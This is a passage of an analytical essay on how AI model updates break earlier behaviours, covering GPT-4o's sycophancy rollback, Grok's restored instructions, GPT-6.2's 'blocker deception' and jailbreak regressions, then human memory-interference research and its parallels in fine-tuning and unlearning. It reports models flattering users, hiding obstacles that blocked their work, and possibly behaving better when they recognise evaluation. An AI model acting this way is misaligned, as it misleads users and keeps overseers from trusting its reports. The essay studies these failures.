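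The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and this probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

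Two changes that each pass testing alone can fail together, even if neither affects the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 0.4 points higher than a flattering one in training. One change reduces that lead by 0.3 and another reduces it by 0.2. The candid answer still wins after either change alone, but after both, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. A test that recorded only which answer the model gave would pass each change separately, while a test that measured the lead would show it shrinking.

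The April changes most likely competed within a single training process, because OpenAI says that each update involves new post-training, which starts from a base model. This makes the case closer to batch editing, where the result is also a compromise among several weighted aims, and it probably doesn't involve a later patch overwriting a finished one. OpenAI also describes the earlier restraint as an effect of its main reward signal, not as a patch with its own test. Nobody can calculate a forgetting score without a score from before the update.

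OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it had liked it.

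That trial was a weak check on this update because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to get high ratings whether or not its answers have improved.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block launches over behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, even if quantitative results looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for some releases and promised to publish known limitations with both small and large updates.

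Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers. This is the best evidence in the case, and it means the fault very likely lay somewhere in the update. But the rollback removed every change at once, so it can't show which combination was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training with one change left out at a time, and it reported no such test in its post-mortem.

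### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, as ARY News reported in *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). If xAI's explanation is right, this did not require retraining the model.

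xAI gave that explanation in a thread on X, which Engadget quoted in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some code upstream of the chatbot. The update unexpectedly brought in a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that were no longer supposed to be in use. They remained active for 16 hours.

One of these lines described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Another instructed it to understand the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply as a human would. As a result, according to The Decoder's summary of xAI's account, Grok mirrored the tone of posts even when they were extremist. xAI said the lines led Grok to ignore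 its core values in some circumstances to make its replies engaging, and to follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The company didn't describe more specifically what the lines overrode, so outsiders can't tell which instructions overrode which others.

The code update accidentally reversed an earlier patch that had retired the old lines. The restored lines then overrode whatever was meant to keep Grok from endorsing hateful posts. This second conflict arose while the model was running, as with Arif and colleagues' stacked prefixes, and xAI could easily reverse it by deleting the lines, without repairing any weights. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system around it and said it would publish the new system prompt.

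xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in the statement that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. That is reasonable if it means that the faulty update left the weights alone. It doesn't follow that the weights played no part, because training determines how readily a model lets one instruction defeat another. The same lines might have produced rude but harmless replies from a different model.

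The offensive posts also followed a deliberate change, which may explain them instead. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek also thought that Grok's training had probably contributed. On 9 July, Musk emphasised another factor, saying that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

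These explanations are compatible. A model told to be politically incorrect and then told to match the tone of hateful posts could behave worse than with either instruction alone. To check, xAI could give the same model the same posts with the weekend line only, with the deprecated lines only, and with both. This would take much less compute than retraining GPT-4o, since only the prompt changes. Until someone runs this test, Grok is a plausible case of interfering instructions, and the main evidence for which instructions were at fault is xAI's own account.

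### Mixed changes from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a more economical model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, released that September. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release.

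Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeated a starker press headline that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, and pointed out that the headline didn't specify what the model was compared with or give a cause. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 1 to 2 per cent and a rise from 20 to 40 per cent are both doublings.

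The results establish that one behaviour improved while another got worse, but not that the first change caused the second. OpenAI's training to make the model respect limits may have damaged another patch by making the model less open about what those limits had prevented. But the two versions differ in other ways too. OpenAI advertises the new models as needing fewer output tokens, and a model that has learned to write less may leave out the sentence about the missing file. Changes to the training data, or to how the training graded finished work, could have the same effect. OpenAI has not published a full list of the training changes, and it has not released a version of GPT-6.2 that lacks only the training against improper actions for comparison.

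OpenAI responded by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and these substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that GPT-6.2 can still notice and report obstacles, and that this behaviour was suppressed rather than erased. However, the instructions are part of Codex, so the model may not receive them when it runs in other software. An update to the surrounding code can also change which instructions a model receives, as happened with Grok.

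The improvement in workplace tasks also calls for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, part of the improvement could come from better recognition. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so even an unchanged score may mean that behaviour has worsened. The scores alone can't establish this, but the concern applies directly to a simulated workplace.

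OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026. Two models' scores from before and after the update are comparable only if the company ran both models on the same version of the test.

### Jailbreak resistance lost between versions

OpenAI also reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in GPT-6.2, although it had already worked on this protection. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, to make sure that old weaknesses had not returned. In response to the regressions in GPT-6.2, it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated.

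The adjustment is a repair patch and carries the usual risk that a model that refuses harmful requests more often may also refuse harmless ones more often. The regression is well documented, but its cause is as uncertain as that of the unreported obstacles.

A similar loss occurred in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI tested its models against jailbreak techniques using StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. The newer model still did better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant, so the update lost only part of the earlier gain. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than its predecessor, which shows that one round of updates can move two related models in opposite directions.

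OpenAI looked into the lower score and found that some of the apparent failures were mistakes by the automated grader, so the score overstated the decline. The rest appeared to be a real regression in how the model handled some requests for help with illicit activities.

The company had also removed from the test set the requests that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. This makes differences between models easier to see. But if testers reuse the shortened set for a later model, they will miss any failures on the removed requests, and those failures would be the clearest sign that an update had broken something.

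### Which losses come to light

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It withdrew one update in that period, but that isn't enough to estimate how often updates fail. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it could have missed a smaller increase in an earlier update, or the loss of some other behaviour that nobody was measuring.

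The failures that became public were also unusually visible. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and many of them could see that it was flattering them. Grok posted on a public network. If an update had weakened refusals for one rare kind of request, the few people who noticed might have been those who wanted the answer, and they would have had little reason to report it. Successful updates leave even less of a record, because companies seldom publish evidence that an old patch still works after a new one.

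Developers expand their test suites in response to the failures people find. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added checks for two deceptive behaviours it had discovered in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was asking for unnecessary confirmations. The checks will cover later models, but no one can see how earlier updates affected the same behaviours unless the company reruns the tests on old versions.

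The same model name can refer to different versions. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it ended tasks too soon and got stuck in unproductive loops. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI believed some of these testers had missed improvements made just before launch. If so, their reviews describe a slightly different model from the one the public received, and comparing those reviews with later experience would confuse the two versions.

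Companies also have an interest in giving the less embarrassing explanation for a failure. It is less embarrassing to blame a stray piece of code than to admit that a model endorses hatred when asked to be blunt, or to blame "too much weight on feedback" than to admit overruling expert testers. OpenAI did admit overruling its testers, which makes its post-mortem more credible than if the company had blamed only the training.

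Some of the missing evidence probably exists already. OpenAI says it tests adjustments independently before combining them, so it should have results for at least some changes tested alone. If it published those results beside the combined model's scores, readers could see whether one change had already weakened a behaviour or whether the behaviour failed only when several changes were combined.

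## Human experiments on how new learning affects an old memory

A company can seldom rerun an update with one change left out. Psychologists can do something similar by having one group of people learn two things and another group only one. MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, credits John Bergström with the first such experiments, in 1893. Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card. When he moved the piles and had them sort the deck again, they took considerably longer and kept reaching for the old locations. The slowdown almost vanished when the second deck had different words or pictures, so tiredness could not explain it.

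### Two answers to one cue

Most later experiments used lists of word pairs. A person first learns a list that pairs nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal". The person then learns a second list with the same syllables but different adjectives, so "dax" now goes with "keen". Psychologists call this the A-B, A-C design, where A is the cue, B the old answer and C the new one. Measuring retroactive and proactive interference requires a separate control group for each.

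| Effect measured | Experimental group | Control group | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroactive interference | Learns A-B, then A-C | Learns A-B, then does an unrelated task | The old answers (B) |
| Proactive interference | Learns A-B, then A-C | Does an unrelated task, then learns A-C | The new answers (C) |

People forget part of any list as time passes. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) measured this forgetting with a control group, who crossed out digits for as long as the other subjects spent on the second list.

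### Whether the old answer is lost or outcompeted

Someone who can't produce "regal" may have lost the memory, or may still have it but think of "keen" first. John McGeoch argued in 1932 that the failure comes from competition between the two answers. On this view, learning "keen" leaves "regal" as strong as before, and at the test the person gives the stronger answer. If the two are about equally strong, they can block each other, and the person says nothing.

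Melton and Irwin (1940) tested whether competition alone explains the interference. If it did, more practice on the second list should make people mistakenly give more second-list words when they try to recall the first. Interference grew with practice and then levelled off, but these intrusions rose at first and then fell sharply. Melton and Irwin therefore proposed a second cause, unlearning, in which the old answers come to mind while people study the second list, turn out to be wrong and grow weaker.

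Intrusions may also have fallen because people who had practised the second list thoroughly knew which list "keen" belonged to, so they thought of it, rejected it and stayed silent. Underwood tested this by allowing eight seconds for each answer instead of the usual two, which should have left time to reject the wrong word and find the right one. The extra time did not reduce the interference, so unlearning remained a plausible explanation.

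Barnes and Underwood (1959) tested recall without making people choose between the old answer and the new one. People learned eight syllable–adjective pairs until they got the whole list right once. They then had 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials on the second list, depending on their group. At the end, they saw the eight syllables and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each. Because they had time to give both answers, a strong memory of "keen" should no longer have stopped them from writing "regal". Recall of the first list still fell steadily as practice on the second increased. McLaren (1993), in *APECS*, reports that it fell from 100 per cent to around 50 per cent by the time people had nearly mastered the second list.

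For some years, researchers took this as proof that new learning weakens old memories. But the test may not isolate that weakening. *A Model for Interference and Forgetting* (Mensink and Raaijmakers, 1988) lists four studies from the 1960s in which an earlier list reduced recall of a later one even when people could write both answers. Unlearning can't explain that result, because people studied nothing after the later list that could have caused them to unlearn it. Either some competition between answers remains in the two-answer test, or another process also reduces recall, possibly output interference, in which writing down some answers makes the remaining ones harder to recall.

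There is also direct evidence against simple overwriting. Martin reported in 1971 that whether people recall the old answer to a cue is independent of whether they recall the new one. If people remember half of the old answers and 90 per cent of the new ones, independence means that they can give both for about 45 per cent of the cues. If "keen" had replaced "regal" in memory, people who remembered "keen" should have been unusually bad at remembering "regal". Independence is still compatible with the whole first list weakening at once. Leo Postman had already proposed something like this in the late 1960s, suggesting that people learning the second list suppress the first set of answers as a group.

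Delprato's own experiment suggests that some of the missing answers were only hard to recall. Before the two-answer test, some people tried to recall the first list 12 times without being told whether they were right. These attempts improved recall of the first list for people who had learned two lists, but not for the controls. Spending the same seven minutes on an irrelevant task had no effect. The unlearning theory held that wrong answers weaken because nothing rewards them, which would mean that the unrewarded attempts should have made recall worse.

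Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972) showed this more clearly in a later experiment on short-term memory. They gave people three names of games to remember on each of four trials. Recall usually declines over such trials as similar items accumulate. The first three sets were outdoor games and the fourth was indoor games, but people didn't notice the difference unprompted. Telling them about it before they studied the fourth set improved their recall, and MacLeod reports that telling them only at recall did too. A hint at recall can't change what a person stored earlier, so the words must already have been in memory.

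### Similar material and similar settings

Robinson (1920) found that how much new learning impairs recall of older material depends on how similar the two are. Müller and Pilzecker, who first named retroactive interference, had claimed in 1900 that similarity did not matter. Robinson had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes, then spend three minutes on one of five activities. Their recall was much worse after studying more four-digit numbers than after multiplying such numbers, studying consonants or poetry, or reading prose.

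Two lists can be similar in several ways. McGovern (1964), who had published the 1959 experiment under the name Barnes, compared four kinds of second list. Delprato describes what she expected each kind to damage. In the examples below, the first list contains dax–regal and teg–sleek.

| Second list | Example | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Same cue, new answer | dax–keen | The link from cue to answer, and access to the old answers |
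| New cue, same answer | vop–regal | The link from answer back to cue |
| New cue, new answer | vop–keen | Access to the old answers |
| Same words, paired differently | dax–sleek | The links in both directions |

The results matched, with a few inconsistencies. The third row is the surprising one, because its two lists have no words in common. To explain it, McGovern proposed that the setting also acts as a cue. A person learns "regal" both as an answer to "dax" and as one of the words that belong to this task in this room, and the second list gives the task and the room a new set of words.

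Bilodeau and Schlosberg (1951) found that people who learned the two lists in two distinctive rooms recalled the first list better than people who learned both in one room. Postman, Keppel and Stark (1965) found much less unlearning when the lists had different types of answers, with letters in one and adjectives in the other.

These effects have been shown mostly with arbitrary pairs. Hall (1955) tried a similar design in a classroom with invented anthropology texts and could not show that reading a second text impaired memory of the first more than reading no second text. Slamecka (1960) found interference between texts that increased the more people studied the second one, so the effect is not confined to syllables, though it is probably harder to produce when the material makes sense.

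### Forgetting caused by earlier lists

Psychologists had paid much less attention to proactive interference until Underwood (1957) used it to explain why similar studies reported very different rates of forgetting. The subjects, mostly students, learned a list of similar material until they could recall it perfectly once, and came back a day later. In some studies they had forgotten 20 per cent of the list, and in others nearly 80 per cent. Underwood found that the number of lists the subjects had already learned in the laboratory explained almost all of the variation (Wixted, 2004, *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*). People who had learned many lists forgot most of the new one.

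The conclusion also changed how psychologists interpreted the field's oldest data. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first forgetting curves in 1885, tested only himself and had memorised an enormous number of lists. Underwood argued that earlier reports had overestimated the normal rate of forgetting, perhaps by a factor of three.

Experiments agree with this comparison across studies, which could mislead on its own because the studies differ in more than one respect. Greenberg and Underwood (1950) had already found that recall of a final list fell steeply as the number of earlier lists increased, and Keppel and Underwood (1962) showed that one earlier item was enough to harm short-term recall of the next.

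Underwood suggested that even the remaining 20 per cent came mainly from things people had learned before they entered the laboratory. Later experiments did not support this suggestion. Underwood and Postman (1960) reasoned that people should forget three-letter words such as "age" faster than meaningless strings such as "ati", because the words have more old associations. Over a week, people forgot both at the same rate. Underwood and Ekstrand then found that an earlier list caused interference when people practised it in one sitting, but not when they spread the practice over four days, as people do with most learning outside a laboratory.

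A sleep experiment also suggests that old answers are not the main reason people forget new ones. Ekstrand (1967) had people learn two lists with the same cues and then either sleep or stay awake for eight hours. Sleep improved memory for both lists. If old answers were the main cause of forgetting, preserving them better should have made the new ones harder to recall. Wixted concludes that everyday forgetting comes mostly from ordinary mental activity, which disturbs recent memories before they become stable, whether or not it resembles what was learned.

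### Old answers that return, and faster relearning

After people learn a second list, their answers from the first sometimes seem to come back. Underwood (1948) tested people five hours after they had learned two lists and found that they recalled the second one better. After two days, they recalled both equally well, because recall of the second list had declined while recall of the first had not. Underwood compared this to spontaneous recovery in animals, where a response that stopped because it was no longer rewarded reappears after a rest.

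Mensink and Raaijmakers show how an old answer can return without any memory being repaired. In their model, a person's surroundings and state of mind consist of many small elements, of which only some are active at any moment. Learning a pair ties it to the elements active at the time, and recall works better the more of those elements are active again. Elements switch on and off at random. If *K* elements of some kind exist and *A*₀ of them are active at the start, the expected number active after time *t* is

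A(t) = Ks + (A₀ − Ks)e^(−(β+γ)t), where s = γ/(β + γ)

Here β is the rate at which active elements switch off and γ is the rate at which inactive ones switch on, so *s* is the share of elements active in the long run.

In an invented case, there are 160 elements and 40 are active at any time, so *s* is one quarter. The first list is tied to 40 elements and the second to a different 40. Just after the second list is learned, 36 of its elements are active and 4 of the first list's are. If the chance of giving the old answer depended only on these numbers, it would be 4 in 40, or 10 per cent. In the long run, 10 elements from each list are active, and the chance would rise to 50 per cent. The new answer has lost its advantage, although neither memory has changed. Mensink and Raaijmakers use the full model to reproduce most of the classic results, including retroactive interference, without assuming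 unlearning.

The fact that a model can work without unlearning doesn't prove that people don't unlearn. Old answers also return less reliably than the textbook term "spontaneous recovery" suggests. Koppenaal (1963) found no recovery when people could write both answers, and Postman, Stark and Fraser (1968) found it only in specific circumstances. The recovery may often be a renewed tendency to give the old answer when people can give only one.

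Relearning can reveal a memory that a recall test misses. Ebbinghaus introduced the method, which Crumplab's *Memory I* describes. In one experiment, he practised 70 lists, each with eight rows of 13 nonsense syllables, until he could recite each row once without a mistake, and relearned them after delays that started at 20 minutes. The saving is the share of the original effort that he no longer needed:

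saving = (first attempts − later attempts) / first attempts

If a row took 20 attempts to learn at first and 12 to relearn, the saving is 40 per cent. Ebbinghaus studied ordinary forgetting, so his savings results alone don't show that a memory survives learning a competing list.

Relearning does not always show savings. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They learned the 40-second delay no faster the second time, which French takes as a sign that the 8-second training had erased the first memory. Rats that first learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. They had apparently stored two separate times, while the rats trained in sequence had kept adjusting one.

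### The same test on a neural network

McCloskey and Cohen gave the paired-list test to a small neural network in 1989. Some of its inputs represented the syllable and others the list, so "dax" with the first-list signal should produce "regal" and "dax" with the second-list signal should produce "keen". They trained the network on the first list and then on the second. They used backpropagation, which adjusts every weight to reduce the error on the current examples and is still the basis for training language models.

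People still recalled about half of the first list after training on the second, but the same amount of training left the network with almost none of it. The network lost the old answers before it could give any of the new ones correctly. At the end of training, it responded to the first-list signal and "dax" with "keen". McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

They found the same in simple arithmetic. French gives the figures for a network that learned 17 sums involving the number one and then started learning 17 sums involving the number two.

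| Training trials on the new sums | Old sums still correct, per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 to 5 | 20 |
| Five more | 1 |
| 15 | 0 |

In the first trials of the new training, the network even got 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 wrong, although both sets included them. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the size of the network, the learning rate and the amount of practice on the first list, and froze some of the weights. None of this solved the problem. In 1990, Ratcliff reported similar losses in other networks.

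The network could hold both lists, since it learned both perfectly when training alternated between them. When it learned the lists in sequence, nothing in the second stage penalised it for losing the first list, so training moved the weights to a solution for the second list alone. McLaren changed only the learning rule and showed that the architecture was not at fault. His rule assigned a separate internal unit to each combination of list and syllable, then protected that unit. On the same task, the modified network gave the best-matching answer for every pair on both lists.

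The comparison with people isn't quite fair to the network, because it began with random weights while a student already knows a language. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared from later learning in a highly regular domain if they first trained the network on a random sample from that domain. French also reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, as Hetherington and Seidenberg showed with a version of Ebbinghaus's measure, though later work found that some of the forgetting was deeper.

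McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that people are spared such severe interference because the brain uses two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the neocortex learns them slowly, mixed with older material, much as the network did when its training alternated between lists.

### Changing a memory just after recalling it

The account of the hippocampus and neocortex relies on consolidation, the process by which a new memory becomes stable. Reconsolidation is the proposal that recalling a stable memory makes it unstable again, so the brain must store it a second time, and it can change in the meantime. If this is right, the effect of new learning on an old memory depends on whether the person has just recalled it.

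Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with an electric shock. A day later, they played the tone alone to make the rats recall the fear, then injected anisomycin into the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Anisomycin stops cells from making new proteins, which they need to store a lasting memory. The next day, these rats froze much less at the tone than rats that had received a harmless injection.

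The most important control group received the drug without hearing the tone first. These rats later froze as usual, so the drug did not erase a memory they had not recalled. The drug also had no effect when injected six hours after the tone. Rats that received it right after recall still froze four hours later and lost the response only by the next day, which suggests that the drug interfered with storing the memory again rather than with feeling fear.

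Few experiments on people can use such drugs, so Walker, Brakefield and colleagues (2003) used new learning to disrupt the old memory. People practised tapping a short sequence of keys. The next day, some of them briefly repeated it before learning a second sequence. On the third day, that group was less accurate on the first sequence than before. People who learned the second sequence without first repeating the old one did not lose accuracy.

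Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues (2007) had students learn a set of everyday objects. Two days later, the students learned a second set, some after being reminded of the first session. Two days after that, the reminded students included many objects from the second set when recalling the first. Students who had not been reminded rarely did so. Reminded students who were asked to recall the second set did not add objects from the first. Reminded students also did not mix the sets when they were tested right after learning the second.

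Although the reminder led the students to recall some wrong items, it did not reduce the number of first-set objects they recalled. So the experiment gives no evidence that new learning erased anything. This result is usually called "updating", but the word means something different here from the loss of fear in the rats.

### Failed replications

Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) repeated the finger-tapping experiment four times, with 64 people in total, and never found the loss of accuracy. They then ran three related experiments with 48 people, who had to remember sequences resembling phone numbers or passwords. Recalling the old sequence before learning a new one seemed to protect it. This is the opposite of what reconsolidation predicts, but it agrees with many studies showing that retrieval strengthens memory. Experiments this small can easily miss a small effect, but four repetitions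 would be unlikely to all miss one as large as the original study reported.

Attempts to repeat other well-known results have also failed. In 2010, Schiller and colleagues reported that people permanently lost their fear of a conditioned signal if they were reminded of it shortly before learning that it was now safe. Chalkia and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure in a preregistered study and found no lasting benefit. Luyten and colleagues (2021) gave rats various drugs after they recalled a tone they had learned to fear, but could not produce the expected amnesia. This was not an exact repeat of the experiment from 2000, because they injected the drugs into the body rather than directly into the amygdala, but many other studies had reported success with injections into the body.

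The published evidence as a whole is more favourable. Scully, Napper and Hupbach (2017) combined studies of human memory for events and concluded that disturbances after a reminder change what people later recall, and that new learning reliably adds intrusions. Such an analysis inherits any publication bias in the studies it combines and can't fully correct for it.

### Conditions that might decide when a memory becomes unstable

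Supporters of reconsolidation expect some failures because they think recall makes a memory unstable only under certain conditions, the best known of which is surprise. Pedreira and colleagues (2004) found in crabs that a reminder left the memory open to disruption only when what followed differed from what the animal expected. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2013) reported the same for learned fear in people, using the drug propranolol.

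The age and strength of the memory may matter too. Suzuki and colleagues (2004) found that mice needed a longer reminder before a drug could disrupt an older or more strongly trained fear. But the evidence on age is inconsistent. The rats in the 2000 experiment lost a two-week-old fear, and Scully and colleagues found larger effects for older human memories.

The length of the reminder could explain the problems in the finger-sequence experiments. De Beukelaar and colleagues (2014) reported that repeating the old sequence for less than a minute made the memory of it vulnerable to disruption by new learning, while longer repetition did not.

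Each of these conditions is plausible, but together they make the theory hard to test. When an experiment fails, supporters can say that the reminder was too long, too short or not surprising enough. The theory would be much stronger if researchers could measure whether a memory had become unstable before they tried to change it, and then predict which attempts would work.

### Explanations in which the old memory stays

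Sederberg, Gershman and colleagues (2011) explained the object-list result without assuming that the old memory becomes unstable. They proposed that the reminder brings the setting of the first session back to mind while the person learns the second set. The new objects would then become tied to both settings, while the old objects remain tied only to the first. People asked for the first set would therefore recall objects from both sets, while people asked for the second would recall only the new ones. This explanation reproduces the one-way mixing using the same kind of drifting context that Mensink and Raaijmakers used for word lists. A follow-up by Hupbach and colleagues supports the emphasis on setting, since it found that returning to the original room was the part of the reminder that mattered. The explanation fits less easily with the absence of mixing on an immediate test.

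A similar argument applies to amnesia caused by drugs. Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues (2015) proposed that a rat given a drug while a memory is active stores the drugged state as part of that memory, and later fails to recall it because that state is missing. When they gave the drug again shortly before the test, the memory returned. Ryan and colleagues (2015) blocked protein synthesis in mice after training, which produced the usual amnesia. When they then used light to switch on the cells that had been active during learning, the mice showed the fear they had seemed to lose.

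Erasure is very hard to establish, because when an attempt to recover a memory fails, a better cue might still have worked. A successful recovery does prove that something survived, but it doesn't follow that every memory survives. The experiment by Ryan and colleagues also disturbed storage after first learning, and a memory that an animal has recalled and stored again could behave differently.

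### How secure the findings are

The table ranks the findings from most to least secure.

| Rank | Finding | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning a new answer to an old cue reduces recall of the old answer, more so with similar material | Over a century of experiments with control groups |
| 2 | Earlier lists reduce recall of later ones | Very strong in the laboratory, but absent when people spread out their earlier practice |
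| 3 | A simple network trained in sequence forgets far more than people do | Found by separate researchers, though the size depends on prior training and the learning rule |
| 4 | Some of what people seem to have forgotten is still in memory | Hints and repeated attempts bring answers back, but nobody can say what share survives |
| 5 | Old answers return by themselves after a delay | Appears mainly when people may give only one answer |
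| 6 | A drug given just after recall weakens an animal's memory | Many positive reports and a well-chosen control, but some failed repeats and a dispute over whether the memory is gone |
| 7 | New learning just after recall rewrites a person's memory | Repeated failures with finger sequences, and a simpler explanation for the object lists |

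## Which human findings predict what happens in language models

A well-established finding about people can still predict a language model's behavior poorly, because the model may lack whatever produces the effect in people. The table lists five human findings, with the predictions about models that follow from them and a result that would refute each prediction.

| Prediction | Matching operation on a model | Result that would refute it | Verdict |
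|---|---|---|---|
| New learning harms an old answer more when the old and new cues are alike | Editing or fine-tuning on facts whose keys overlap with old ones | Equal loss whether or not the keys overlap | Well supported |
| A displaced answer often survives and can return | Replacing or unlearning an answer, then changing the prompt or training further | No prompt or repair brings the answer back, and retraining is no faster than in a model that never had it | Well supported, but some losses last |
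| Strong or repeated earlier learning impairs later learning | Changing an answer that the model has learned many times | A new answer takes hold equally well however often the model learned the old one | Supported for removal, mixed for replacement |
| Recalling the old answer just before an update makes replacement more complete | Asking the question, then editing the answer | The same edit works equally well without the question | Weakest of the five; fails in its literal form |
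| Spacing practice, or mixing old material with new, reduces loss | Replay during later training | Equal loss with and without replay, or with spaced and bunched reviews | Mixing mostly supported, spacing unclear |

### Similar cues

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated the effect of similarity from the effect of the amount of new learning. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about subjects with either name-like labels, such as "Bergadena", or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The damage grew sharply with the number of name-like subjects, but random identifiers caused almost none, even after a million new facts. A shortage of storage can't explain the difference, because the model has to store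 the facts under either kind of label. A general habit of answering carelessly can't explain it either, because both kinds of training should have encouraged that habit.

Edits follow the same pattern. Duan and colleagues found much more interference between edits to one subject than between edits to different subjects, and *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) shows mathematically that interference between successive edits depends on how much the stored facts overlap. This overlap is between the model's internal vectors rather than between meanings, as ROME's contradictory marriage edits showed.

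Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught people and small neural networks where six plants belong on a ring in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between the two positions. Both then learned six new plants, for which the angle was the same, 30 degrees different or 180 degrees different, before returning to the first six. With the 30-degree change, people and networks did better at the start of the second task than with the 180-degree change, but they were also more likely to apply the new angle to the old plants. The networks switched completely to the new angle. Some people kept the two rules apart, but had a slower start on the second task. The two sets of plants had nothing in common, so the similarity was in the rules, and the result supports a broader prediction than one limited to similar cues.

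The prediction applies to similar cues with different answers, since similarity does no harm when the old and new answers agree. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports a related experiment in which a network learned faster when two tasks matched fully and showed interference when they were similar but not identical.

The link between similarity and interference is less certain for safety patches. Hsiung and colleagues found that similarity between safety data and later training data had only a small and inconsistent effect. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) reports that simple patterns describe which old examples a model forgets when it learns particular new ones. This makes forgetting partly predictable, but the patterns need not reflect similarity.

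### Old answers that survive

A model that seems to have lost an answer may still give it in response to a different prompt. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, then used only questions and answers to make them unlearn facts such as a person's employer. Models taught to reply "I don't know" still scored at least 98 per cent at completing the biographies. With gradient ascent, larger models lost the answers to the questions but kept more of the biographies. People in the hint experiments likewise failed with one cue and succeeded with a better one.

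Further training can also bring an answer back. *CATA* (2026) describes a model that unlearned several classes one after another. Its accuracy on each class dropped when it unlearned that class, then partly recovered after later unlearning requests.

Palit and colleagues give a reason to expect this, since fine-tuning on new facts can shift all the old ones together and hide them. At the lowest point of the collapse in their simplified model, the right answer to most old facts still ranked first among the answers from the old list. The model's output no longer came from that list, which resembles Postman's suggestion that people suppress a first set of answers as a group.

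Delay alone cannot restore a model's old answer, because its weights stay the same between training runs. Either the prompt or the weights must change. Some losses also last. As fine-tuning continued in Palit and colleagues' experiments, undoing the common shift recovered less and less of what the model had lost.

### Strong or repeated earlier learning

Krishnan and colleagues repeated one group of biographies ten times as often as another during the original training. After unlearning, the smallest model answered questions about both groups equally badly, but it kept about 20 points more accuracy at completing the frequent biographies than the rare ones. The people were invented, so little besides repetition distinguished the groups. OLMo-7B, a model trained on real text, also forgot rarely mentioned capitals faster than frequently mentioned ones.

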